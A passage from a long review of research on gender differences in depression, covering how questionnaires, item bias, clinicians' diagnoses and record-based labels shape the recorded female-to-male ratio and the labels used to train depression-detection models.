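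Pellowski and colleagues tested Martin and colleagues' scale more directly by giving a German version, the GIDS-15, to 1,173 people recruited online. Scores run from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five symptom groups (traditional depressive symptoms, stress, anxiety, aggression and substance use). Women averaged 2.04 and men 1.95, which was not a significant difference. Women and men in this sample did not differ significantly on the traditional symptoms either, so although the overall result resembles the American one, there was no gap for the extra symptoms to close.

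In a second sample, of 418 people with alcohol problems, women scored higher on the full scale (2.18 against 1.84). Aggression was equally common in women and men in both samples. The scale measures male-type symptoms poorly, with only two questions each on aggression and substance use. In the second sample, the reliability of the two substance questions was 0.22, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually hope for at least 0.7.

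In *Masculine depression and acute mental health burden* (Von Zimmermann, Weinland and colleagues, 2026), depressed men and women had similar scores for male-type symptoms, which is evidence against a separate male illness. The researchers gave the MDRS-22, a questionnaire on these symptoms, to patients with moderate or severe depression in two German hospitals. On its scale of 0 to 7, the median was 1.60 for 91 men and 1.80 for 72 women, and the difference was not significant. The researchers use "masculine depression" to mean a pattern of behaviour that either gender can show. All the patients had reached a hospital, so little can be concluded from them about men whose depression nobody has noticed.

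Cavanagh, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Symptom endorsement in men versus women with a diagnosis of depression*, compared many symptoms and found differences in only three. Women reported more changes in appetite or weight, and men reported more misuse of alcohol and of other substances.

The diagnostic manuals now reflect the theory a little more. The DSM-5-TR text mentions that depressed men are more prone to substance use, risk-taking and poor impulse control, as Pellowski, Wiessner and colleagues (2025) note in *Further Validation Study of the Gender-Specific Binary Depression Screening Version (GIDS-15)*, but the nine diagnostic criteria have not changed. The ICD-11, the World Health Organization's latest disease classification, mentions irritability as a possible feature of depression in adults. In Martin and colleagues' data, women reported irritability more often than men, so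 counting it would not obviously raise men's share of diagnoses.

### Differential item functioning

Other researchers keep the existing questions and check whether each one works the same way in women and men. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if women and men who are equally depressed tend to answer it differently. The usual model treats the chance of a "yes" as a curve that rises with the person's level of depression:

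P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's level of depression, b is the level at which half of people say yes, and a is how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a question about crying has an a of 1.5 for everybody and a b of 1.0 for women and 1.8 for men. Among people with a θ of 1.0, 50 per cent of women and 23 per cent of men say yes, although all of them are equally depressed. When only b differs, as here, women are more likely to say yes at every level of depression. When a differs, the difference between women and men changes with severity.

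Crying is the item that researchers most often find to be biased. Carleton, Thibodeau and colleagues (2013), in *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale*, combined three North American samples totaling 4,622 people and compared women's and men's response curves for all 20 questions on the CES-D. The curves clearly differed only for "I had crying spells," which the researchers left out of their recommended 14-item version. *The Reliability and Validity of the Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale* reports the same result among Chinese university students. *State of the psychometric methods* reports differential item functioning (DIF) in three of 51 depression questions: two about crying and one about disliking one's body. Men had to be more severely depressed than women before they agreed with these three items.

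A biased question affects the gender gap only as much as it changes the total score, and the crying question is worth at most 3 of the 60 points on the CES-D. In *General and specific components of depression and anxiety in an adolescent population*, girls were 0.52 standard deviations more depressed than boys. The difference fell to 0.49 after the researchers allowed for bias in "I cried a lot" and "I thought I looked ugly", so bias in these two questions accounted for about 6 per cent of the gap. In *Dimensionality and scale properties of the Edinburgh Depression Scale (EDS)*, a study of patients with diabetes, women scored up to 0.46 points higher on crying than equally depressed men, but other questions were biased in the opposite direction, and the total scores hardly differed.

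Leach, Christensen and Mackinnon, in *Gender differences in the endorsement of symptoms for depression and anxiety*, found no important gender bias in the Goldberg scales, a pair of questionnaires. They fitted one model in which every question had to work the same way in women and men, and another in which the questions could work differently. The second model fitted barely better in all three age groups, which ranged from people in their early twenties to people in their early sixties.

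The largest effect appears among teenagers, who also have the widest gap. *Measuring depressive symptoms during adolescence* (Bulhões, Ramos and colleagues, 2017) tested about 2,000 young people in Porto with the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II), a 21-item questionnaire. At 13, boys scored lower than equally depressed girls on sadness and crying, but higher on feeling punished and on loss of interest in sex. At 17, four items were biased (sadness, crying, self-dislike and tiredness), and boys scored lower on all of them. Removing those items narrowed the gap at 17, but depression remained more common in girls. However, sadness is one of the two core symptoms of depression, so a scale without it measures something slightly different.

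The PHQ-9, which has no question about crying, does well in tests of whether its questions work the same way in both genders. Saunders, Moinian and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 across males and females*, used the answers of 165,872 people starting psychological treatment in London. They first required each question to have the same link to underlying depression in both genders, and then the same baseline score as well. The second requirement reduced a standard index of fit by 0.006, which was the largest drop at any step but less than the 0.01 that researchers usually tolerate. *Internal structure and factorial invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire −9 (PHQ-9)*, a study in Argentina, and *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)*, a study in Peru, also found that the questions work similarly in both genders.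 The Peruvian study cites one exception, in Dutch primary care patients at high risk of depression, where sleep problems were more closely tied to depression in women and loss of interest was more closely tied to it in men.

Biased questions explain a small part of the gender gap, and probably very little of it when the measure is the PHQ-9. A model that reads free text isn't limited to the PHQ-9's questions. If it learns that mentions of crying are a strong sign of depression, it will tend to give a woman a higher score than an equally depressed man.

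However, DIF analysis estimates how depressed people are from the same questionnaire it is testing, so it would not detect men understating every symptom by the same amount. They would look less depressed, and no single question would stand out. In *Assessing the dimensionality of the CES-D using multi-dimensional multi-level Rasch models*, women were slightly more likely to agree with all the items, which could mean that they were more depressed or more willing to say so.

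### Physical symptoms

Fatigue and poor appetite have many causes besides depression. If women report them more often for other reasons, they will reach the five-symptom threshold more easily. *Gender Differences in the Prevalence of Somatic Versus Pure Depression* (Silverstein, 2002) used a US survey from the early 1980s to divide people with major depression into those who had appetite problems, sleep problems and fatigue ("somatic depression") and those who lacked at least one of the three ("pure depression"). Somatic depression affected 2.8 per cent of women and 1.4 per cent of men, while pure depression affected 2.3 per cent of women and 1.7 per cent of men, so the somatic type accounted for about 70 per cent of the total difference. Silverstein thought somatic depression was a real illness brought on by the limits of women's traditional roles, not a measurement error.

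People with more symptoms overall are also more likely to have any three particular symptoms, so Silverstein's result could merely reflect more severe depression in women. To address this, Delisle, Beck and colleagues (2012), in *Revisiting Gender Differences in Somatic Symptoms of Depression*, studied outpatients with major depression at two US clinics. They paired 470 men with 470 women who had exactly the same score on the 14 emotional and cognitive items of the BDI-II. They then compared scores on the other seven items, which cover energy, sleep, irritability, appetite, concentration, tiredness and interest in sex.

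Women scored 1.3 points higher than men on the seven physical symptom items (confidence interval 0.7 to 1.8), or 4 per cent of their total score. The whole difference came from loss of energy, appetite, tiredness and loss of interest in sex. Average scores for sleep problems were identical. Delisle and colleagues called the difference very small and concluded that physical symptoms are unlikely to explain why depression is more common in women.

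Their conclusion is a little too strong. Before matching, the women's average total was only 2.3 points above the men's, so 1.3 points is more than half of the gap at those two clinics. It is about 0.11 standard deviations of the total score, compared with the pooled difference of 0.27 in the general population. If the same excess existed outside clinics, it would be a noticeable part of the gap in BDI-II scores. The PHQ-9 would be less affected, because it asks about tiredness only once and doesn't ask about interest in sex. The differences that Delisle and colleagues found for tiredness and appetite would raise women's scores by only about half a point out of 27.

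They also misread Silverstein's figures of 2.8 and 1.4 per cent, which are shares of everyone in the survey, as shares of people with depression. They then argued that a type found in so few patients could not matter much. Among people with major depression, Silverstein's somatic type made up 55 per cent of the women (2.8 out of 5.1) and 45 per cent of the men (1.4 out of 3.1). The somatic type is therefore not rare among people with depression, but the matched comparison is still the better test because it holds the other symptoms constant.

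### Reluctance and recall

Shi and colleagues argue that women notice and report mild or moderate depression, while many men report it only once it is severe. They cite evidence that men are less likely to express emotions, more ashamed to seek help, and more likely to forget past episodes that did not meet the criteria for a diagnosis. They also cite studies of patients in which the gender gap disappeared among the severely depressed, and a Danish population study in which the gap was significant only when minor depression was included.

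If these findings held up, they would be good evidence of under-reporting, because in the bell-curve example a real difference made the ratio grow, not shrink, as the threshold rose. But patients with severe depression have already reached treatment, and surveys of the general population contain so few severe cases that a real gap can easily fail to be significant. The survey figures also show the opposite pattern, with a ratio of about 2 in US interview diagnoses and about 1.6 with the looser PHQ-9 cut-off, although the surveys differ in other ways too.

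Forgetting can distort surveys that ask about the past year or a lifetime. It can hardly explain the ratio of 1.6 on the PHQ-9, which asks only about the past two weeks, but it could explain some of the difference between 1.6 and 2. It could also have biased Martin and colleagues' lifetime scales, if men forget a sad month more easily than a fight or a drinking problem.

Men's reluctance to report symptoms is harder to measure. Amenson and Lewinsohn (1981) divided people into groups with high, medium and low CES-D scores and compared the men and women in each group. According to ThinkIB, a website for psychology teachers, men and women did not differ in how they labelled their own behaviour or in whether they had sought help. This counts against the idea that women are quicker to call the same feelings depression. But like DIF analysis, the comparison would miss a man who hides his symptoms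 on the questionnaire, because he would end up in the low group.

One way to test whether men are more reluctant than women to report symptoms is to present the same questions either as a test of depression or as a survey of everyday hassles. Men who are ashamed of depression should admit to more symptoms in the hassles version. In a small experiment, the description affected men's and women's answers differently, but a small experiment cannot show how much of a national gap is due to reluctance. The US health survey's switch from interviewers to recorded audio should also have made embarrassing answers easier to give, but the rise in high scores was similar in females and males. If men had been much more reluctant than women to admit symptoms to an interviewer, their rate should have risen more, although other things changed over the same years.

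None of this rules out under-reporting by men, which probably happens to some extent. A lower cut-off for men is one possible remedy but produces more false alarms. Shi and colleagues cite a recommendation to set the cut-off six points lower for men than for women. At that cut-off, the questionnaire detects 72 per cent of depressed men but also flags 36 per cent of men who are not depressed.

When researchers test a model against questionnaire scores, some depressed men would look healthy because they under-report their symptoms. If the model correctly flagged these men, the test would count them as false positives.

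### The argument from suicide

In 2021, men died by suicide at 2.2 times the rate of women, according to World Health Organization estimates quoted by Jabłonka and colleagues (12.3 deaths per 100,000 males and 5.6 per 100,000 females). Shi and colleagues report that more than 90 per cent of people who die by suicide had a psychiatric disorder, mainly depression. They argue that women would also have more suicides if they really had more depression, so surveys must be missing many depressed men.

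The usual explanation for men's higher suicide rate is that they choose more lethal methods. Jabłonka and colleagues cite studies in which women attempted suicide more often, while men's attempts were more often fatal and left less chance of rescue. Shi and colleagues dispute that women make more attempts. They say that the higher figures for women include self-harm without an intention to die, and they cite a review that found 1.21 male attempts for every female one. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since it is often unclear whether somebody who took an overdose meant to die. But even if the figure of 1.21 is right, the same review found 1.97 male deaths for every female one, so men's attempts must still be more often fatal.

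Men's higher rates of alcohol and drug problems complicate the argument further, because these problems raise the risk of suicide whether or not the person is depressed. If such problems and depression are separate disorders, as Regier holds, men would have more suicides without having more depression.

The Global Burden of Disease estimates put the current prevalence of major depression at about 3.4 per cent in females and 2.2 per cent in males. If suicide depended only on depression, and depressed men were no more likely than depressed women to die by suicide, men's prevalence would have to be 2.2 times women's, or about 7.5 per cent, to produce 2.2 times as many deaths. Surveys would then have to be missing seven in ten depressed men. Even the male-type scale of Martin and colleagues, which was designed to find such men, put men's rate at only 1.2 times women's.

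## How clinicians diagnose women and men

For a depression diagnosis to appear in a patient's record, the patient has to see a doctor, they have to discuss mood, and the doctor has to recognise the depression and record it. Women and men can differ at each step, and small differences can compound into a larger gap in recorded diagnoses.

*Gender differences in positive screen for depression and diagnosis among older adults* reports a survey of 3,786 older Chileans, in which 36.4 per cent of women and 20.9 per cent of men screened positive for depression on the PHQ-9, a ratio of 1.7. Among those who screened positive, 34.1 per cent of the women and 18.8 per cent of the men said they had received a diagnosis. As a result, 12.4 per cent of all the women and 3.9 per cent of all the men had both a positive screen and a reported diagnosis, a ratio of 3.2. Severity explains part of the increase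 in the ratio, because major depression made up 34 per cent of the women's positive screens and 28 per cent of the men's. The survey can't show whether the rest arose because men stayed away from doctors or because doctors missed their depression.

### Deciding to see a doctor

People usually have to suspect that something is wrong before they ask for help. In *Mental health literacy and attitudes in a Swedish community sample*, 36 per cent of women and 21 per cent of men recognised depression in a written description of a depressed person. Many of the others put the problem down to stress or everyday troubles. Of the 23 respondents who were depressed at the time, 39 per cent recognised depression in the description, which was not significantly different from the rate among the other respondents.

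Franco, Moorthy and Abrahamsson (2025), in *Gender Differences in Recognizing Depression and Seeking Help*, gave 401 Americans four scenarios each. For most scenarios, a computer drew a PHQ-9 score between 5 and 21 and picked symptoms to match it. Everybody also saw one fixed scenario with a score of 4. Women identified the symptoms as depression in about 95 per cent of their answers, and the men's rate was 5.3 percentage points lower. The gap was 14.5 points in the mildest scenarios and disappeared in the severe ones, which nearly everybody recognised.

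The experiment shows that women have a lower threshold than men for calling symptoms depression. The researchers describe this as men failing to recognise depression, but men may have been more accurate about the mild scenarios. The mildest scenario scored 4, far below the usual cut-off of 10, and most people with that score are not depressed, yet 87 per cent of women called it depression. Respondents also tended to overrate the severity of the milder scenarios, women more so than men. If people act on these judgements, clinics will see more women than men with mild depression, and also more women who are not depressed.

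The experiment found no overall gender gap in seeking help across all six possible sources of help. Men were 6.1 points less likely than women to say they would go to a specialist source such as a general practitioner (GP) or therapist. They were also 4.2 points less willing than women to seek help when the symptoms were their own, but not when they were somebody else's. These differences are modest and come from answers to hypothetical questions, so the gaps in real behaviour may be larger or smaller.

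Friends and relatives probably don't widen the gap much by judging women and men differently. *Mental health perceptions of depression in men and women* (2023) asked 430 people how much evidence they would need before suspecting or confirming depression in a man, a woman or a person of unspecified gender, and found more similarities than differences.

### Being asked

Depressed patients may tell their doctor only about back pain or poor sleep, so a diagnosis may depend on whether the doctor asks about mood. *Understanding primary care physicians' propensity to assess elderly patients*, a US study based on videotaped visits and surveys, found that doctors seldom assessed older patients for depression, and did so even less often when doctor and patient shared the same gender and race. This unexpected result is a reason to doubt that sending men to male doctors would detect more depression.

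Doctors also notice depression more often in patients who want help. Sinnema, Terluin and colleagues followed 444 Dutch patients who had screened positive for anxiety or depression (*Factors contributing to the recognition of anxiety and depression in general practice*, 2018). Their GPs recognised a problem in 160 of them (36 per cent). The odds of recognition were 2.5 times higher in patients who said they needed psychological care or were already getting it. The researchers left out anyone whose GP had diagnosed anxiety or depression in the previous six months, so GPs recognise more patients overall than this figure suggests. They did not test whether recognition differed between women and men. But if men less often feel they need help, as the American experiment suggests, GPs would miss a larger share of men than of women even if they treated every patient alike.

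The researchers counted a problem as recognised if the GP had written words such as "worrying", "grief" or "feeling down", because diagnosis codes alone strongly understate what GPs notice. A GP may well know that a patient is depressed without entering the code.

### Experiments with identical patients

Researchers can test whether clinicians judge women and men differently by showing the clinicians a description of an invented patient, called a vignette, and changing only the patient's gender. The symptoms are the same, so they cannot explain a difference in diagnosis.

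Link, Stern and colleagues (2011), in *Diagnosis and Management of Depression in 3 Countries*, showed videos of actors playing patients to 384 randomly chosen primary care doctors, 128 each in Germany, Britain and the United States. The patient had seven symptoms of depression and was a man or a woman, 55 or 75 years old, and a janitor or a teacher. Nearly 90 per cent of the doctors listed depression as a possible diagnosis. German doctors diagnosed it more often in women, whereas British and American doctors diagnosed it more often in men (P = .0251). American doctors also asked women more questions than they asked men, while European doctors asked men more.

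The researchers suggest that medical schools in some countries had begun to teach that depression in men is common and often missed. That is possible, but they tested many outcomes against many patient and doctor characteristics, so some differences of this size would appear by chance.

Two American experiments used video vignettes of elderly patients who were white or African American, and male or female. In *Effect of race and sex on primary care physicians' diagnosis and treatment* (Kales, Neighbors and colleagues, 2005), 85 per cent of 178 primary care doctors diagnosed major depression, with no significant difference by the patient's sex or race. In *Race, Gender, and Psychiatrists' Diagnosis and Treatment of Major Depression*, 81 per cent of psychiatrists tested at a national conference made the diagnosis, for about 85 per cent of the male patients and 77 per cent of the female ones.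 Diagnosis rates did not differ significantly across the four videos, but in regression models men's odds of a diagnosis were 1.8 times women's (confidence interval 1.03 to 3.26). The ratio of the two percentages is only 1.1. Still, most accounts of bias predict a difference in the opposite direction.

Cwik, Papen and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, gave 475 German psychotherapists a written description of a severely depressed man or woman. The patient's gender made no significant difference to the diagnosis or the recommended treatment. However, the confidence intervals are wide enough that the odds of failing to make any diagnosis could have been less than half as high for one gender as for the other, or nearly twice as high. More than 40 per cent of the therapists who began the survey dropped out before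 the end. Cwik and colleagues list three earlier vignette studies in which therapists diagnosed depression more often in women and four that found no effect. Their own meta-analysis of 22 studies of mental disorders in general found that the patient's gender did not cause misdiagnosis.

In *General practitioners' management of depression symptoms in Somali refugee and Norwegian patients* (Harris, Binder and colleagues, 2021), 133 Norwegian GPs each watched one of four filmed consultations. The patient's gender had few effects, all small, although GPs suggested sick leave most often for the Norwegian woman. The experiment did not isolate the effect of gender, because the women in the films spoke of guilt and self-blame while the men were irritable and in a bad mood.

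These experiments don't support the idea that clinicians generally diagnose depression more readily in a woman than in a man with the same symptoms. But most of the patients were clear cases, so most clinicians made the right diagnosis, which left little room for a difference between women and men. Bias may be stronger in a ten-minute appointment with a patient whose complaints are vague.

The experiments also did not include any patient who was merely sad, tired or grieving. They can therefore detect a tendency to miss depression in men, but even with more participants they could not detect a tendency to diagnose it in women who don't have it.

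### Doctors and their own patients

The alternative is to interview real patients and compare the results with their doctors' conclusions. The largest such study, *Gender Differences in Depression Detection* (Potts, Burnam and Wells, 1991), covered 523 clinicians and 23,101 patients. It used a standardised interview, the Diagnostic Interview Schedule, to decide who was depressed. Medical practitioners were less likely to identify depression in men who had it than in women who had it, and mental health specialists were more likely to wrongly identify depression in women than in men. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for severity and other characteristics.

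General doctors missed depressed men, while specialists diagnosed depression in women who did not have it. The study is 35 years old, and doctors may diagnose differently now, but few later studies distinguish these two errors as clearly.

*Women are far more likely than men to have their depression diagnosed*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a study of 508 patients at a university medical center in the early 1990s. A year after their first visit, 19 per cent of women and 9 per cent of men had a diagnosis of depression. Among patients with symptoms of depression, women were 72 per cent more likely than men to be diagnosed. The women had more symptoms on average (6.4 against 4.3 on the Beck Depression Inventory) and made more visits (4.0 against 3.1), which gave doctors more chances to notice. Doctors diagnosed only 28 per cent of the patients with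 moderate to severe symptoms.

A Slovenian comparison gives weaker evidence in the same direction. Rifel, Švab and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of demographic factors on recognition of persons with depression and anxiety*, asked family doctors to list every diagnosis they knew of in 10,710 patients, whether or not it was in the file. The doctors listed depression for 3.8 per cent of women and 1.8 per cent of men. At about the same time, trained interviewers found major depression in 6.5 per cent of women and 4.4 per cent of men in a separate sample of 1,118 patients. The female-to-male ratio was 2.1 in the doctors' diagnoses and 1.5 in the interviews, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the samples contained different people, the comparison cannot identify which patients the doctors missed.

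According to *The influence of general practitioner and patient sex on the treatment*, women made up 66 per cent of the 87,629 people newly diagnosed with major depression in Catalan primary care between 2017 and 2019, or about two women for every man. The share was 65 per cent among patients of male GPs and 67 per cent among patients of female GPs, so the GP's gender seems to have little effect on this ratio.

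### The Swedish cohort

*Is the diagnosis and treatment of depression gender-biased?* (Bacigalupe, Martín and colleagues, 2024) uses two separate diagnoses for each person. The data come from a study of residents of Kungsholmen, a district of Stockholm, who were 60 or older when researchers examined them between 2001 and 2004. Excluding people with dementia or missing data left 1,091 men and 1,850 women.

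The research diagnosis came from a semi-structured interview in which doctors rated each person's psychiatric symptoms. Other researchers, who did not know whether the person was a man or a woman, then applied the DSM criteria to these ratings. They counted both major depression and minor depression, which requires only two to four symptoms. Bacigalupe and colleagues call this diagnosis "partially gender-blind" because the interviewing doctors knew each person's gender.

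The clinical diagnosis came from the Swedish National Patient Register, which covers hospital stays and specialist outpatient care. People counted as diagnosed if, in the previous five years, they had received a code for a depressive episode, recurrent depression, a persistent mood disorder or mixed anxiety and depression.

The research diagnosis identified depression in 4.5 per cent of men and 5.2 per cent of women, and the register in 6.0 and 9.7 per cent. Adjusted for age, the female-to-male prevalence ratio was 1.06 in the research diagnosis (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.50) and 1.63 in the register (1.23 to 2.16). The published percentages imply these counts:

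| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Research diagnosis, also in the register | 17 | 42 |
| Research diagnosis, not in the register | 32 | 54 |
| No research diagnosis, but in the register | 48 | 137 |
| Neither | 994 | 1,617 |
| Total | 1,091 | 1,850 |

Among people without the research diagnosis, 4.6 per cent of men and 7.8 per cent of women had a register diagnosis, a significant difference (P = .001). Among people with the research diagnosis, 34.7 per cent of men and 43.8 per cent of women had a register diagnosis, but this difference could easily be due to chance (P = .29), since the group included only 49 men and 96 women.

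Women might have more diagnoses because they have more symptoms or see doctors more often. Adjusting for the severity of current symptoms reduced the register ratio from 1.63 to 1.48, and also adjusting for use of health services reduced it to 1.44 (1.10 to 1.88). The adjusted ratio was 1.75 among people under 78 and 1.09 among older people. The ratio was 1.65 among former non-manual workers and 0.83 among manual workers, but the manual group was small and its confidence interval ran from 0.47 to 1.48.

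Bacigalupe and colleagues conclude that doctors diagnose depression in women too readily and may overlook it in men. Their results fit this conclusion, but the register goes back five years, while the interview covers the person's current state. A woman who was severely depressed three years earlier and recovered would appear in the table as a possible over-diagnosis.

The researchers reply that there is no clear evidence that women and men recover at different rates. But the women in this cohort were more likely to be taking antidepressants. If treatment helped, women who had been depressed would be more likely than men who had been depressed to be well by the time of the interview. Adjusting for current symptoms can't correct for this, because those symptoms don't show how ill people were when the doctor saw them.

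The register also excludes primary care, where most people with depression get treatment. Some of the 32 men and 54 women who look undiagnosed probably had a diagnosis from their GP. The researchers expect that adding GP records would widen the gap, since women visit GPs more. This is plausible but untested, because they did not have those records.

The research diagnoses were nearly equal, but the confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.50 allows for depression being up to 50% more common in women. Women with the research diagnosis also had more severe symptoms than the men, averaging 14.7 against 12.4 on a 60-point scale, so doctors had some reason to diagnose and treat more of them. Like a questionnaire, the research diagnosis would miss a man who concealed his symptoms. The sample came from a well-off part of one city, and the results may not apply to younger or poorer patients.

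### Treatment

In the Swedish cohort, 5.3 per cent of men and 9.8 per cent of women took antidepressants. Adjusted for age, women were 1.79 times as likely as men to take them. The ratio fell to 1.66 when the researchers also accounted for current symptoms, and to 1.30 when they added the register diagnosis. Adding use of health services left it almost unchanged at 1.31 (1.04 to 1.64). Most of the difference in treatment is therefore associated with the difference in diagnosis, but a smaller difference remains between women and men with similar records.

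Among people with the research diagnosis, 16.3 per cent of men and 34.4 per cent of women took antidepressants (P = .022). The difference is large, but it rests on only 8 men and 33 women who took them, and the women were more severely ill. Bacigalupe and colleagues suggest that doctors may worry more about sexual side effects in men. Among people without the research diagnosis, 4.8 per cent of men and 8.4 per cent of women took antidepressants. Some of them were probably taking the drugs for anxiety, and others may have had no symptoms because the drugs were working. The researchers didn't know why doctors had prescribed them.

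Brody and Hughes report that in the US health survey, 43.0 per cent of females who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 had received counselling or therapy from a mental health professional in the past year, compared with 33.2 per cent of males with such scores. Impairment was similar in the two groups, and about 31 per cent of each said that their symptoms made work, home or social life very or extremely difficult.

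The survey found 1.6 depressed females for every depressed male. Multiplying the depression rates by the therapy rates gives about 6.9 per cent of all females and 3.4 per cent of all males who were depressed and had received therapy, a ratio of 2.1. Therapists would therefore see a wider gender gap than the survey found, even if they made no wrong diagnoses. The figures don't show whether men were less likely to seek therapy, get a referral or accept one. *Mental health professionals view about the impact of male gender* cites evidence that men who show depression through aggression or drinking receive less favourable care than men with more typical symptoms.

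### Telling over-diagnosis from under-diagnosis

Over-diagnosis means that somebody without depression gets a diagnosis of it, and under-diagnosis means that somebody with depression does not. Both over-diagnosis of women and under-diagnosis of men make the recorded gap wider than the real one, so the size of the recorded gap can't distinguish them. If p is the share of a group that is depressed, s the share of depressed people with a recorded diagnosis, and f the share of people without depression who have one anyway, then

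recorded rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Under-diagnosis of men lowers s for men, and over-diagnosis of women raises f for women. In the Swedish data, women's recorded rate was 3.7 percentage points higher than men's. Of that difference, 0.7 points came from people with the research diagnosis and 3.0 from people without it. Taken literally, these figures imply that over-diagnosis of women accounts for about four fifths of the gap.

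But f also includes people who had recovered. In the register, 26 per cent of diagnosed men and 23 per cent of diagnosed women were still depressed at the interview. If doctors had diagnosed many more women on weak grounds, the women's share should have been clearly lower. The small difference could mean that women really had more episodes in those five years and that treatment ended them sooner. It could also mean that doctors use a lower threshold for women throughout, and so diagnose more real cases as well as more false ones.

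Researchers could get better evidence on over-diagnosis by interviewing patients within a few days of a new diagnosis and having someone who doesn't know their gender apply the DSM criteria. If a smaller share of the women than of the men met the criteria, doctors would be over-diagnosing women. A cheaper study would remove the gender from the clinical notes and have other clinicians judge them, though a doctor who already believes that a patient is depressed may write down mostly the symptoms that fit. Researchers could also test for over-diagnosis experimentally, using vignettes of people who fall just short of the criteria.

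To measure under-diagnosis of men, researchers would have to interview patients whose doctors have not diagnosed depression, as Potts and colleagues did. A trial of routine screening could then show why doctors miss depression in men. If the main reason is that doctors don't ask, giving every patient a questionnaire should raise men's diagnoses more than women's. If men also hide their symptoms on questionnaires, the trial would not show this rise, and researchers would need information that doesn't come from the patient, such as reports from relatives or later suicide attempts.

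Potts and colleagues' results suggest that gender bias in depression diagnosis depends partly on who makes the diagnosis. A model trained on general doctors' diagnoses might learn from records in which some depressed men are undiagnosed, while one trained on specialists' diagnoses might learn from records in which too many women are diagnosed.

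## What the labels in training data record

Labels for a depression model can come from doctors' diagnoses, questionnaire scores, experts' readings of hospital notes or people's own statements on social media. Studies that use health records also differ in their labels. *Prediction and diagnosis of depression using machine learning*, a review of 19 papers, lists one that used ICD-9 codes from visits to a medical center and another that used psychiatrists' diagnoses of teenagers. Each kind of label reflects only some of the steps between illness and record, so the female-to-male ratio in the training data depends on which kind a team picks.

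### Questionnaire scores

A questionnaire label doesn't require a visit to a doctor or a clinician's judgement, so gender differences in help-seeking and diagnosis don't affect it unless all the participants come from a clinic. Any difference in how women and men answer the questions does affect it, and using a cut-off score introduces errors.

Negeri and colleagues found that the sensitivity of the PHQ-9 did not vary with sex, so the difference in accuracy comes only from women's slightly higher false positive rate. In the earlier example, where 8 per cent of women and 4 per cent of men had major depression, a questionnaire equally accurate for both sexes reduced the ratio of women to men from 2 to 1.16. If the false positive rate is instead 16.5 per cent for women and 13.5 per cent for men, in line with the median difference of 3 percentage points, the questionnaire flags 22.0 per cent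 of women and 16.4 per cent of men, a ratio of 1.34. This is closer to the true ratio only because the questionnaire mislabels a larger share of healthy women than of healthy men.

The cut-off with the best combined sensitivity and specificity was 11 for women and 9 for men. Negeri and colleagues advise against separate cut-offs because the gain was only 1 or 2 points. A team that used them would label fewer women and more men as depressed from the same answers.

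### Diagnosis codes

Many depressed patients never get a diagnosis code. In *Enhanced Depression Phenotyping Using Machine Learning and Electronic Medical Records* (Lin, Martin and colleagues, 2026), reviewers read the charts of 3,032 adult hospital patients in Calgary and found depression in 18.1 per cent, or about 549 people. ICD codes identified only 20.0 per cent of them. In a later group of 10,659 adults, codes identified 6.1 per cent.

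Methods that used the notes did much better than codes. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. In the first group, codes had an F1 of 32.6, a keyword search of the notes 66.7, and a classifier trained on medical terms extracted from the notes 76.7. That classifier identified 76.4 per cent of the depressed patients in the first group and 92.3 per cent in the second. *Case Identification of Depression in Inpatient Electronic Medical Records*, a review of 20 papers, also concluded that definitions based on codes were less sensitive than algorithms that used only other parts of the record.

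Given the sensitivity and F1 of the codes in the first group, about 88 per cent of the patients with a code did have depression in their charts. The codes therefore produce few false positives but miss most cases. When false positives are few, the ratio of women to men in the labels is roughly the true ratio multiplied by the codes' sensitivity in women divided by their sensitivity in men. If codes caught 23 per cent of depressed women and 17 per cent of depressed men, a difference of 6 percentage points, the ratio in the labels would be about 1.35 times the true one. The Calgary figures above combine women and men, so they don't show whether this happened there.

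Chart review can also miss depression, because reviewers can find only what somebody wrote down. In *Validation of a case definition for depression in administrative data*, reviewers at 64 Canadian family practices counted a patient as depressed if the chart documented a major depressive episode, or an antidepressant prescription together with low mood.

Researchers can measure the gap between illness and recorded diagnosis more directly for diseases that have a blood test. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, used data from 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, which tested everyone's blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor had asked for it. Of the participants whose results were in the diabetic range, 19 per cent had no diagnosis or treatment on record, as did 62 per cent of those whose haemoglobin was low enough for anaemia. Over the next five years,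 doctors recorded anaemia more often in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived, by 11 percentage points, and more often in non-white than in white participants, by 14 points. Many people would have guessed the opposite, so an evaluator should measure the direction of a label error rather than assume it, including for gender and depression.

### The MIMIC-III annotations

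Much of the research on gender and depression in clinical notes uses one set of labels, which clinicians made by reading notes from MIMIC-III. *A Corpus for Detecting High-Context Medical Conditions in Intensive Care Patient Notes* (Moseley, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes 1,102 discharge summaries and 1,000 nursing notes, chosen with a focus on patients who returned to intensive care several times in a year. Pairs of one clinical researcher and one resident physician marked every note for 13 conditions, and could mark a note "unsure" to get help from a more senior doctor.

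Under the annotation guide described earlier, a diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or an act of self-harm is enough for a depression label. The guide gives the example "Citalopram restarted once taking POs", meaning that the patient went back on an antidepressant once able to swallow pills. The example doesn't mention mood, symptoms or a diagnosis, and the patient might take citalopram for anxiety.

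The dataset's page, *Phenotype Annotations for Patient Notes in the MIMIC-III Database* (Moseley, Celi and colleagues, 2020), words the rule differently. It requires a diagnosis of depression, treatment of depression, or arrival in intensive care with symptoms of depression, including self-harm. Under that wording, an antidepressant for nerve pain would not count, but psychotherapy for depression would. Anyone reusing the labels needs to know which wording the annotators followed, and the citalopram example suggests they followed the broader rule on prescriptions.

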